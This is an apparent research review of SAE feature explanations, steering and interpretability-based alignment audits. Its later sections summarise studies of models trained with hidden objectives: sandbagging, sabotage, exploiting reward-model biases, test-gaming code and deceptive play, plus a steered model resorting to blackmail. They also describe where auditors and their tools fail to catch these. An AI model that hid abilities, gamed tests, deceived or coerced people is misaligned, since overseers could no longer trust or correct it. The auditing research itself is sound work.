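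The text that activates a feature and the text it promotes can have different meanings, and sometimes only one of them has a clear meaning. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B write words associated with reputation. The text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and competition but promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

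Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned this distinction into two scores. They first multiply a feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into token scores (a technique called the logit lens). The 20 tokens with the highest results are the ones the feature seems to promote. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they have the model continue "In my experience," while they strongly amplify the feature. They find the listed token that the model now ranks highest and compute

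(1 − r/V) · p

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary. The output score is this value minus the same value without amplification. A score of 0.8 therefore means roughly that the model has become 80 percent likely to write a token from the list next.

One feature in an early layer, with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero, fires on the word "primary". When the researchers turned it up, the output didn't change at first, but then the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". When they turned up a feature in a later layer, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, the model continued a story with readable text about a girl with her "hair a mess".

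The team scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Input scores were high in early layers, output scores were high in late layers, and both were low in the middle. Few features scored high on both, and those that did tended to produce words that commonly follow the listed word, such as "lenses" for a feature about "contact".

Filtering by output score improved steering on AxBench's concepts for Gemma 2 9B:

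| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered features with AxBench's published SAE scores. Their unfiltered features already scored much higher than AxBench's, so the filter itself improved scores by a factor of 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other. The average also leaves out concepts whose features didn't pass the filter, and filtering doesn't help a user who needs one of those.

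They also conclude that activations poorly predict which features steer well. But their input score tests that claim only narrowly, because it measures whether a feature fires on the same tokens that it promotes. A feature can score zero and still have an explanation that predicts its activations perfectly.

### Ninety SAEs, compared as wholes

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study that relates an explanation score to steering. This is not the Wang team whose harmonic-mean score came up earlier. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 features each, across three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured each SAE's interpretability as the average detection score of 1,000 features, then steered with 100 of those features and averaged their AxBench scores.

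They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. Take every pair of SAEs and check whether the one with the higher interpretability score also steers better. Without ties,

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Over 4,005 pairs of SAEs, τ was 0.298, with a 95 percent interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The more interpretable SAE was therefore also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs, whereas chance would give 50 percent.

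Some of that agreement may come from differences in sparsity. Among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, τ was 0.54, but it fell to 0.18 at 160 and was slightly negative at 520 and 820. The average over the six sparsity levels was 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. The correlation also varied by design, from 0.42 for JumpReLU SAEs (whose features activate only above a learned threshold) to −0.20 for Gated ones. These figures are rough because there were only 18 SAEs per design.

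The comparison is between whole SAEs, so a user can't rely on it to pick a feature. In an invented example, one SAE has two features with detection scores of 0.9 and 0.7 and steering scores of 0.1 and 0.3. Another has detection scores of 0.8 and 0.6 and steering scores of 0.0 and 0.2. The SAE with the higher average detection score also has the higher average steering score, but within each SAE the feature with the higher detection score has the lower steering score. A positive τ between SAEs is compatible with any relation between detection and steering scores within an SAE.

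### Choosing features by how much they disturb the next token

Wang and colleagues suspected that features with no effect on the output were hiding the relation, so they looked for a way to remove them. Their selector runs the model once normally and once with a single feature amplified, then compares the next-token probabilities. For the k likeliest tokens, with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, they define token confidence as

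C = −(1/k) · (log p₁ + … + log pₖ)

and rank features by the absolute change in C. They group the ranked features into tiers, test the tiers for steering and keep the best tier for each SAE.

They treat a lower C as higher confidence, which isn't always right. With k = 2, an even split between two tokens gives C = 0.69, while a 99-to-1 split, which is far more confident, gives 2.31. The mistake doesn't affect the selection, because they ignore the sign of the change.

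| Average steering score | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports an average gain of 52.52 percent over the output score. The averages in the table imply gains of 41, 37 and 13 percent, so the larger figure must come from a different way of averaging. Perhaps it averages the percentage gains of individual SAEs, where a small improvement on a low starting score can be a large percentage. Keeping the tier that steers best also favors the selector somewhat, since the best of several noisy results tends to be partly lucky. Even so, the three methods rank in the same order on all three models.

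It's surprising that this works, because the selector measures only whether the feature affects the next token and uses neither the explanation nor the concept. It was still a better guide than checking whether the feature promotes particular tokens.

The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain in steering score from selection was −0.069, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07. The team takes this to mean that interpretability stops mattering among the features that steer best, but it shows only that more interpretable SAEs don't gain more from selection. Their selected features could still steer better. For example, if selection roughly doubled every SAE's steering score, the SAEs would keep almost the same order, and steering would still correlate with interpretability at about 0.3. The percentage gains would differ only by noise, so they wouldn't correlate with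 interpretability.

### Testing explanations against the model's output

Other studies work with individual features or neurons, and the earliest found almost no link. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether neurons that GPT-4 had labeled with a concept carry that concept through GPT-2's computation. The researchers ran prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", which GPT-2 should complete with 2024, then reran them with some neurons set to the values they take on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001. The score is the share of swaps that produce the expected answer.

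The tasks involved unit conversion, comparing numbers, verb tense and capital cities. For each task, the researchers ranked a layer's neurons at random, by the score of their GPT-4 explanation, or by their real activations, with neurons that were high on the concept's tokens and low on others ranked first. They then swapped the top 1 percent, 6 percent and so on up to the whole layer. The explanation ranking did about as well as the random one, except on tasks with numbers, where it did somewhat better. The activation ranking did far better than both. In the first layer, its top 20 percent of neurons accounted for 80 percent of the effect.

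So a neuron's activity did predict its influence here, but the explanations and their scores did not preserve that information. This fits the high error rates the same researchers found in these explanations. However, they never found a neuron that could change the answer alone, so the result concerns groups of hundreds of neurons.

Paulo and colleagues wrote separate explanations for what features do to the output. Their explainer sees the tokens whose probabilities rise most when a feature is amplified, and sums up what the feature promotes. To score such an explanation z, they let the model write a few words with the intervention (text i) and without it (text g), and ask how much likelier z seems as a description of the altered text:

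S = E[log p(z | i)] − E[log p(z | g)]

The E stands for an average over prompts and generated texts, and a language model, the scorer, supplies the probabilities. If z is "numbers" and the scorer gives it a probability of 2 percent after normal text and 10 percent after altered text, that pair contributes log 5, or about 1.6. A strong enough push makes any feature easy to describe, because the model then writes the same thing every time. The team therefore adjusts each push until it changes the next-token probabilities by a fixed amount, measured by KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another).

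Explanations of real SAE features scored higher than shuffled explanations and explanations of random directions, so the score reflects something about the features. Scores were higher in layers closer to the output. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, the scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores.

That correlation compares the scores of two different explanations of each feature, one of the text that activates it, scored by fuzzing, and one of its effects, scored by intervention. Features whose inputs were hard to describe had effects that were slightly easier to describe, but this isn't evidence that good detectors steer badly. Nobody checked whether an explanation that does well on fuzzing also predicts the feature's effects. A high intervention score also means only that the effect is easy to name, not that it is useful. A feature that makes the model write only numbers would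 score well on intervention but get zero on AxBench, because the model would be ignoring its instructions.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues did put the same explanation through both kinds of test. On the input side, a description passes if sentences written to fit it activate the feature more than neutral sentences do. On the output side, a language model sees the description and three sets of texts, one written while the researchers amplified the feature and two written while they amplified other features. The description passes if the judge picks the right set, which happens a third of the time by chance. (Faithfulness in *FADE* is a similar output test.)

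They compared descriptions written from activating text with descriptions written from the tokens the feature promotes. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions from activating text passed the input test 86 percent of the time, compared with 71 to 74 percent for descriptions from promoted tokens. For SAE features in Gemma 2's residual stream (the running internal state that each layer adds to), descriptions from activating text passed the output test 49 percent of the time, compared with 55 to 57 percent for descriptions from promoted tokens.

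For the Llama neurons, the team also tested descriptions that another group had picked from several candidates by simulation score. Picking them this way raised the pass rate to 90 percent on the input test, which checks the same kind of thing that simulation scoring measures. On the output test, these descriptions still did worse than the ones written from promoted tokens. Descriptions that combined both sources of information generally did best, and for Gemma 2 they beat the best single source by 6 to 10 points on both tests.

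The two kinds of description often agree. The team compared them by hand for 100 features and found 41 pairs similar and 13 unrelated. In 23 pairs, the promoted tokens suggested a broader version of the same concept, and in another 23, the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. But the comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

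### Features with the same label and different effects

An explanation can correctly describe when a feature fires without distinguishing it from other features that fire on the same text. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features of a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Both fire on the word "green" and promote green-related tokens. When asked for the color of grass, the model answers "green". Suppressing one of the features changes the answer to "red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

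They differ in the later features they influence. The inactive one feeds into features for hexadecimal color codes, the strings of digits that web pages use for colors. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green instead, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

To see if this generalizes, they collected ten groups of three to five lookalike features. In each group, exactly one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. The table shows the average position of the feature that changed the answer, scaled so that 0 is always first and 1 is always last.

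| What the model saw about each feature | Average position |
|---|---|
| Strongest activating text | 0.457 |
| Strongest activating text and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Strongest activating text and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Random guessing would average 0.5, so the activating text was nearly useless for this purpose. The groups were built to be hard in this way, since their members had to look alike, and ten groups are too few to put much weight on the exact numbers. Still, users of labels do face this situation. In one of the team's own cases, several features were about desperation, but only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario when turned up. The features downstream of that one concerned acting on desperation, while those downstream of the others concerned discussing it.

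A feature's geometry can also partly predict how hard it must be pushed to steer the model. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured the smallest push along a feature's direction that made a model refuse 10 percentage points more of a set of prompts. Features with many close neighbors (other SAE features with similar directions) tended to need weaker pushes. The rank correlation between neighbor density and the required push was −0.55 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, −0.29 in a layer of Gemma 2 2B and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B, but it disappeared in the deepest layer tested in Gemma 2 2B. Computing neighbor density requires only the decoder's weights, not text or an explanation.

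Khan and colleagues suggest this is because pushing along one direction also pushes along every similar direction. Steering with a feature in a crowded region would then have a larger effect if its neighbors promote the same behavior. That would make the feature easy to steer with but imprecise, though the paper left side effects for later work. Hard negatives also come from crowded regions, so the features that are easiest to steer with may be among the hardest to describe without false alarms, but nobody has tested this.

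Researchers usually pick features for a behavior by ranking them by how strongly their activations correlate with it and keeping the top few. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that this is suboptimal across several methods and tasks, partly because SAEs split a concept across several similar features, and the selection leaves out some that steer about as well as the top ones.

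### When choosing by detection does work

The best evidence for detection comes from Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*. They skipped automated explanations and labeled features of Gemma 2 9B with the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. A feature counts as active on a post if it fires on more than a certain share of the tokens. For each feature and tag, let u be the share of tagged posts on which the feature is active and v the share of untagged posts on which it is active. Their matching score, a calibrated F1, comes to

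2u / (1 + u + v·(1 − π)/π)

where π is an assumed base rate for the tag. The real base rate drops out, so the score can compare common tags with rare ones. They also required a minimum output score and kept the 50 best matches per forum.

On several forums, the chosen features steered about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, did in AxBench. The comparison is loose because the concepts differ, and tags such as "baseball" are probably easier than Neuronpedia's labels, since prompting also did better with the tags. Two other results are harder to dismiss. Removing the output-score requirement made steering only modestly worse. And when the researchers used Neuronpedia's labels for both the chosen features and random ones, the chosen features still steered better, even without the output score.

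AxBench found that choosing features by detection didn't help, and two differences may explain why its result differs from Jørgensen and Hansen's. First, Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on a fixed list, including concepts for which the SAE may have no good feature, while Jørgensen and Hansen could search all the tags and keep only the closest matches. Second, the two scores treat activity outside the concept differently. AxBench computed AUROC on 144 examples, half of them with the concept, and a feature that also fires on 1 percent of unrelated text would lose almost no AUROC on such a set.

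The choice of π makes the calibrated F1 much stricter. Compare a feature that fires on every baseball post and on 1 percent of the others with one that fires on half the baseball posts and nowhere else:

| Assumed base rate π | All baseball posts and 1% of others | Half the baseball posts only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.67 |
| 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the value by hand to get the best concept grades from steering. A value of 0.5 worked badly, and they settled on 0.001. When the label is the predictor, a feature that activates on an untagged post counts as a miss, and one that stays inactive on a tagged post counts as a false alarm. So the score that selected the best-steering features penalises misses heavily and false alarms lightly.

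This could hold generally, because a feature that fires on baseball and many unrelated things probably has a direction that mixes several meanings, all of which may affect the output, while a feature that fires on only some baseball posts can still have a direction specific to baseball. But Jørgensen and Hansen attribute the benefit to noise in the tags. People often leave out a post's secondary topics, and a low π favors a higher cutoff for "active", so the feature counts as active only on posts that dwell on the subject. They also tuned π together with other settings, so they did not isolate its effect.

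### Replacing the encoder with explanations

EleutherAI put explanations to a demanding test by using them to run the model. If the explanations were good enough, a language model could use them to predict the activations, replacing the SAE's encoder without changing the original model's behaviour.

In early trials, replacing the whole encoder almost destroyed the model's performance. To find out why, the researchers split up the task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B explanations of all the features active on the last token of a 32-token passage and of 1,000 random inactive ones, then asked whether each feature was active on that token. It recognized 42 percent of the active features and correctly rejected about 90 percent of the inactive ones.

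A 10 percent false-alarm rate is far too high here, because the SAE has 131,000 features and only about 50 are active on a given token. That rate would produce about 13,000 false alarms per token. The table uses a fixed hit rate of 42 percent, or about 21 of the 50 active features.

| Inactive features correctly rejected | False alarms per token | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 13,000 | 0.2% |
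| 99.9% | about 130 | 14% |
| 99.99% | about 13 | 62% |

Each false alarm adds a direction that shouldn't be there. If the directions were unrelated and equally strong, 13,000 of them would add up to a vector about 16 times as long as the sum of the 50 real ones. The team estimates that the rejection rate has to reach 99.9 to 99.99 percent. Stricter thresholds didn't achieve this because the scorer was overconfident. When the threshold required more than 99.9 percent confidence, the scorer still marked about 170 features per token as active, and these included a feature that was really active only about 1 percent of the time.

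Misses also hurt performance. Considering only features known to be active, and giving them their true values, removed the false alarms. The model could then recover much of its performance from fewer than half of the active features if these were the strongest ones, but it needed most of them if they were selected at random. Missing a few of the strongest features could change the output drastically. The complete replacement combined false alarms, misses and badly predicted strengths (predicted and true strengths correlated at only about 0.2), so its failure can't be attributed to false alarms alone.

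In this experiment, features with higher detection and fuzzing scores had better hit rates and better rejection rates on the new passages. Giving the scorer each explanation's fuzzing score raised its hit rate from 42 to 58 percent, a larger gain than switching to a model almost nine times as large produced. The scores therefore help in judging how far to trust a label as a detector on ordinary text, even though they are little help in choosing which features to steer with.

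### The error rates nobody has tried

The measures that have best predicted steering results for individual features are based on the output: the output score, the change in next-token confidence and, on thinner evidence, downstream connections. Neighbor density predicts how strong the steering has to be. Among measures based on activations, only the calibrated F1 on tagged text has clearly picked better features, and it compares activations directly with human-written tags, without an automated explanation or a scorer.

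No study appears to have related an explanation's hit rate and false-alarm rate to steering separately. Wang and colleagues used a score that sums hits and correct rejections, and averaged it over whole SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen came closest by changing the weight on one kind of error, but they didn't report how steering varies with each rate. Precision at the natural base rate, false alarms on hard negatives and misses among strong activations are also untested as predictors of steering.

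A direct test would take a few hundred features from one SAE, measure both error rates for each explanation, and steer with every feature at the same KL divergence. It should include the output score, so that a feature with no effect on the output doesn't count against its explanation. It would also need far more passages per feature than most detection tests use, because feature rankings that change with each new sample of passages can't correlate strongly with steering results.

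## Auditing studies: which error rate matters when features are used to inspect a model?

An audit looks for hidden or unwanted tendencies in a model, such as flattering users or withholding information. An auditor can run the model, list the active features and read their labels. The auditor may conclude that the model is concealing something if a feature labeled "concealing information" is active, and that it isn't if the feature is inactive. These two conclusions depend on different error rates, and a good detection score supports only the first.

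### One feature, two conclusions

In an invented example, a million passages of natural text include 1,000 in which somebody conceals information. The feature is active on 500 passages.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Concealment present** | 400 | 600 |
| **Concealment absent** | 100 | 998,900 |

An auditor who infers that the concept is present whenever the feature fires is right for 400 of the 500 active passages, or 80 percent. This is the label's hit rate, and it has to include weak activations if the auditor treats any activation as evidence. Suppose the stronger half of the activations contains 245 real cases out of 250 and the weaker half contains 155. A test on strong activations alone would give a hit rate of 98 percent, but the rate for weak activations is only 62 percent. The auditor could ignore the weaker half, but would then find only 245 of the 1,000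 cases.

"The feature stayed silent, so the concept is absent" is right for 99.94 percent of the inactive passages. That sounds excellent, but 99.9 percent of all passages contain no concealment anyway. The useful number is the share of real cases on which the feature fires, which is 400 out of 1,000, or 40 percent. When the label is the prediction and the feature's activity is the truth, this is the label's precision. (When the feature is the predictor, the names swap, so this 40 percent is the feature's recall and the 80 percent above is its precision.) For a rare concept, if the feature fires on a share s of real cases,

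P(concept | feature inactive) ≈ P(concept) · (1 − s)

so an inactive feature lowers the probability of concealment only from 0.1 percent to 0.06 percent. Random inactive passages rarely reveal this weakness, since only about one in 1,700 contains a missed case, so text written to fit the label is a better test.

The reliability of both conclusions also changes if the concept is more or less common in the audited text than in the text used for scoring. Throughout the table, the feature fires on 40 percent of passages with the concept and 0.01 percent of those without it.

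| Passages with the concept, per million | When the feature is active, concept present | When the feature is inactive, concept present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 29% | 0.006% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 0.06% |
| 500,000 | 99.98% | 37.5% |

Every activation of a concealment feature is a false alarm if the model never conceals anything, even if the label had a high hit rate on natural text. For a model that conceals things half the time, an inactive feature is weak evidence of honesty.

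Checking more passages helps most when a feature's misses are independent. A feature that misses 60 percent of cases would then have only a 0.6 percent chance of missing ten in a row. But features tend to miss the same kinds of cases. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a feature of Gemma 2 9B labeled as detecting mentions of living rooms. It identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. The feature didn't fire on the French phrase at all, so checking a thousand French passages would be no more informative than checking one.

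The same team found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor who relied on that label when the feature fired would draw the wrong conclusion, even though the feature itself is accurate.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) shows how inactive features can mislead in a setting closer to an audit. Language models lied in a game, and the researchers checked features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Most of these features stayed inactive even though the transcripts contained clear lies, and only one, about secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. The labels could still be accurate for ordinary text, because a feature may respond to writing about deception without responding when the model itself deceives someone. Scoring labels on web text can't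 distinguish these cases.

### Features as classifiers

Researchers who have labeled examples of a concept can directly measure how well features track it. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues did this for prompts about biological weapons in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024). They trained linear classifiers to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, using either SAE features or the model's raw activations. They described their results as preliminary.

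On synthetic test prompts, the features did about as well as raw activations or slightly better, as long as the team used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. On the one set of human prompts, raw activations from the last token did better. The features had their clearest lead on prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, where their AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations.

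The team also trained a classifier on the residual, the part of the model's internal state that the SAE fails to reconstruct. This classifier performed about as well as those trained on features or raw activations, so information about a concept can exist outside the features that an auditor inspects. One possible reason is that SAEs underestimate activations, which leaves traces of every feature in the residual.

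Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on 113 yes-or-no datasets, including tasks such as recognizing basketball players and telling whether a headline ran on the front page. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on those features. The baselines were five standard methods applied to raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

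One study tested whether SAE features would help someone who already had the baselines. For each dataset, the researchers selected the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data, first with only the baselines available and then with SAE classifiers added. Selecting on validation data avoids giving SAEs credit for lucky test results.

| Condition | What the team varied | Effect of using SAE features |
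|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets, slightly lower average AUROC |
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Uneven classes | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong training labels | 0 to 50 percent of labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Changed text | Eight datasets with altered language, names or difficulty | Often worse than logistic regression |

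(In the last two conditions, validation data no longer resembles test data, so the team compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression.)

These results seem to contradict the earlier ones, especially on translated text. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the Anthropic team tested only one task and may have used a weak baseline. Taking each feature's highest value across a prompt makes sense, but taking each raw activation's highest value works badly because individual raw activations usually have no separate meaning. In a test on 60 datasets, SAE classifiers that used every token beat last-token baselines 19.6 percent of the time. That fell to 8.7 percent when Kantamneni's team added a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to. The Anthropic team had trained its SAEs on extra biology text, which improved most of its results, so the negative findings for general-purpose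 SAEs may not apply to SAEs built for a particular subject.

Results for deception detection were similar. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared SAE features with raw activations in one layer of Gemma 2 27B. On most datasets, the features scored about the same or slightly lower, but they improved some scores in a setting where deception overlapped with safety-related content.

### What readable features revealed about the data

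Features helped researchers notice problems with their data. In the bioweapons study, one feature pushed the classifier toward "harmless" when a prompt contained instructions for formatting an academic paper. It was active on 10 to 15 percent of the examples in three synthetic datasets, and most of those examples were harmless. When the team removed the feature and retrained the classifier, performance fell on most synthetic datasets but didn't change on the human prompts, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the synthetic data.

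Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar cue in a dataset of human and AI-written text. A feature that fires mostly on punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI text more often ended with a period and the human text with a space.

Another feature exposed faulty labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it didn't match the dataset's label really were ungrammatical. The team had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from the dataset's label on 25 percent of them. On the mislabeled sentences, this single feature was more accurate than a logistic regression trained on raw activations.

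But the team could find both problems without an SAE. The logistic regression also flagged mislabeled sentences, and the human-or-AI classifier responded most to punctuation when run over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text. Features were more convenient because their explanations and examples were already available. A set of features could also reveal several cues, whereas a single classifier gives a researcher only one direction to inspect.

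The team also tested whether labels could improve a classifier. For three datasets with changed text, a language model read the labels of eight features and ranked them by relevance to the task. On two of the datasets, keeping only the most relevant feature raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were small compared with the drop caused by changing the text, so the main problem was that relevant features, like the living-room feature, had stopped firing, not that other features were misleading.

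### Audits of models with planted behaviors

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behavior and see whether others can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that grade answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four blinded teams found the objective. Their tools included SAE features. The game had no benign model, so a team couldn't lose by wrongly suspecting one.

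Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) repeated the game with AI agents. A single agent succeeded 13 percent of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. In one run, the agent used interpretability tools and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which it then confirmed. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning, but agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Anthropic developed the agents on this game, so they may succeed less often on other models.

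Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep a secret word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. Information from SAE features consistently helped an AI auditor guess the secrets, but methods that used only the model's text worked better. To decide which features to show the auditor, the team used

score = mean activation on the selected tokens · log(1/d)

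where d measures how often the feature fires overall. A feature with a mean activation of 10 that fires on half of all tokens scores 6.9, while one with a mean activation of 2 that fires on one token in 10,000 scores 18.4. This keeps common features from crowding out rare ones, but it doesn't take the quality of a label into account. The auditor also knew what kind of secret to look for and that every model had one.

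Sheshadri and colleagues ran the broadest test, using 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviors. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The SAE tool ran the model on 50 generic prompts and listed the 50 most active features on each token. It then dropped features with labels about syntax or other low-level patterns, as well as tokens whose labels had no common theme. Filtering is necessary because 50 prompts of 20 tokens each would produce 50,000 labels, and even with a hit rate of 98 percent, about 1,000 of them would be wrong. But the filter also relies on the labels, so it can drop a relevant feature that has a bad label.

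Agents that could only chat with the model succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs, and the best text-based tool raised this to 58 percent. SAEs provided little benefit for any type of model, though they helped in individual cases. For one model biased against AI regulation, SAE feature labels about AI governance and criticism of government raised success from 1 of 16 runs to 8. Three other tools succeeded in 14 or 15 runs, and the researchers picked this example from many combinations of tools and models.

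Accurate labels sometimes didn't help. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE tool returned a relevant label about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of testing for cheating. Because the agents went wrong after receiving the label, a better explanation score wouldn't have prevented the failure.

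The way researchers plant a behavior also affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train small models to show the same behavior about equally often. The success of four interpretability tools varied greatly with the training method. The team left SAEs out of its main results because it found "little valid signal" in them. A feature label that helps with a behavior planted one way may therefore be no use when the same behavior arises another way.

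### Benign models and false leads

*AuditBench* can't measure how often an agent would wrongly flag a model with no planted behavior, because every model it includes has one. An agent submits ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right, so wrong guesses aren't penalized. False leads can still waste an agent's effort. One tool steered models toward honesty, which often made them claim faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 percent.

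In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors received two models that sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during a test, and three benign models, some with harmless oddities such as frequent double negatives. Before they were allowed to train the models, the auditors wrongly suspected all three benign models and missed one of the sandbagging ones. Once they were allowed to, they classified two of the five correctly.

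The auditors didn't use SAEs during the game. Afterwards, researchers who knew the answers examined features of the two sandbagging models and found some with suspicious labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal. But when they ran the original Llama 3.3 70B on the same tests, its most active feature had the label "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although the model hadn't explicitly refused anything. An auditor could easily have mistaken this for evidence of sandbagging. The team remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

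In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a blind audit in which the auditor correctly distinguished three saboteurs from two benign models. The auditor used transcripts rather than feature labels. The saboteurs weren't trained to hide their behavior, so this was easier than finding a concealed objective.

Neither study has enough benign models to estimate a false-alarm rate. If auditors flag neither of two benign models, the true rate could be as high as 78 percent, and if they flag all three of three, it could be as low as 37 percent (one-sided 95 percent limits). Neither result measures the false leads that feature labels cause, because no auditor used labels during either game.

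### Feature labels and ordinary behavior

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested labels on behavior that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread the range of a function whose parameters were called "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. The researchers collected many such edits and turned them into claims that an edit would change a behavior. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points.

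The false claims serve the same purpose as benign models. An AI predictor read a transcript and estimated the probability that a claim was true, either without tools or with the option to look up the 15 most active features on chosen tokens, along with their Neuronpedia labels. The table gives AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With SAE labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 |
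| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 |

The labels didn't help any predictor, and they made Gemini worse. Changing the number of lookups or tokens made no significant difference for Claude.

The labels did affect Claude's answers, reversing them on 13 percent of the true claims and 8 percent of the false ones. About three-quarters of these reversals were toward "this edit will have no effect". By those figures, accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points on true claims and rose by about 3 on false ones. Claude may have treated the absence of a relevant label as evidence that the edit didn't matter. The paper gives an example of this with another tool, which described the word that had caused the behavior only in generic terms, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the word would have no effect.

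Better labels might not solve the problem. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools usually described both the edited concept and the behavior, but almost never the causal link between them. Even if a label matched its feature's activity perfectly, an auditor would learn only that a concept was present, not whether it caused the behavior. Planted behaviors are easier to audit because narrow training often makes the model represent concepts unrelated to the prompt, so an out-of-place label can itself be a useful clue.

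### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies measured explanation scores and audit success together. Karvonen and colleagues used existing labels without scoring them. So did Sheshadri and colleagues, who separately checked whether a tool's output contained strong evidence of the hidden behavior. That check helps distinguish bad evidence from bad use of it, but it doesn't measure how well a label predicts when its feature is active. A related benchmark, *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), has AI agents search more than 131,000 features for the best match to each of 20 concepts, then scores their choices on how strongly and selectively the features activate and how well they steer the model. It evaluates the choice of feature, not whether the feature's label helps in an audit.

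A direct comparison would keep the model, the features and their activations fixed and change only the labels. Researchers could randomly assign auditors to receive default labels, improved labels or, as a control, labels shuffled among features. On text similar to the audited model's, they would measure each label's hit rate across all activation strengths and how often its feature fires when the concept is present. They could then test whether hit rates predict false leads and whether features' failures to fire when the concept is present predict missed behaviors.

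This would take a large experiment. Detecting a rise in audit success from 35 to 45 percent with 80 percent power would require about 370 independent runs for each set of labels. *AuditBench* has 896 runs per tool, but they cover only 56 models, and repeated runs on one model aren't independent. The experiment would also need many more benign models than any audit so far has used. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate was below 5 percent would take 59 benign models, even if auditors flagged none of them.
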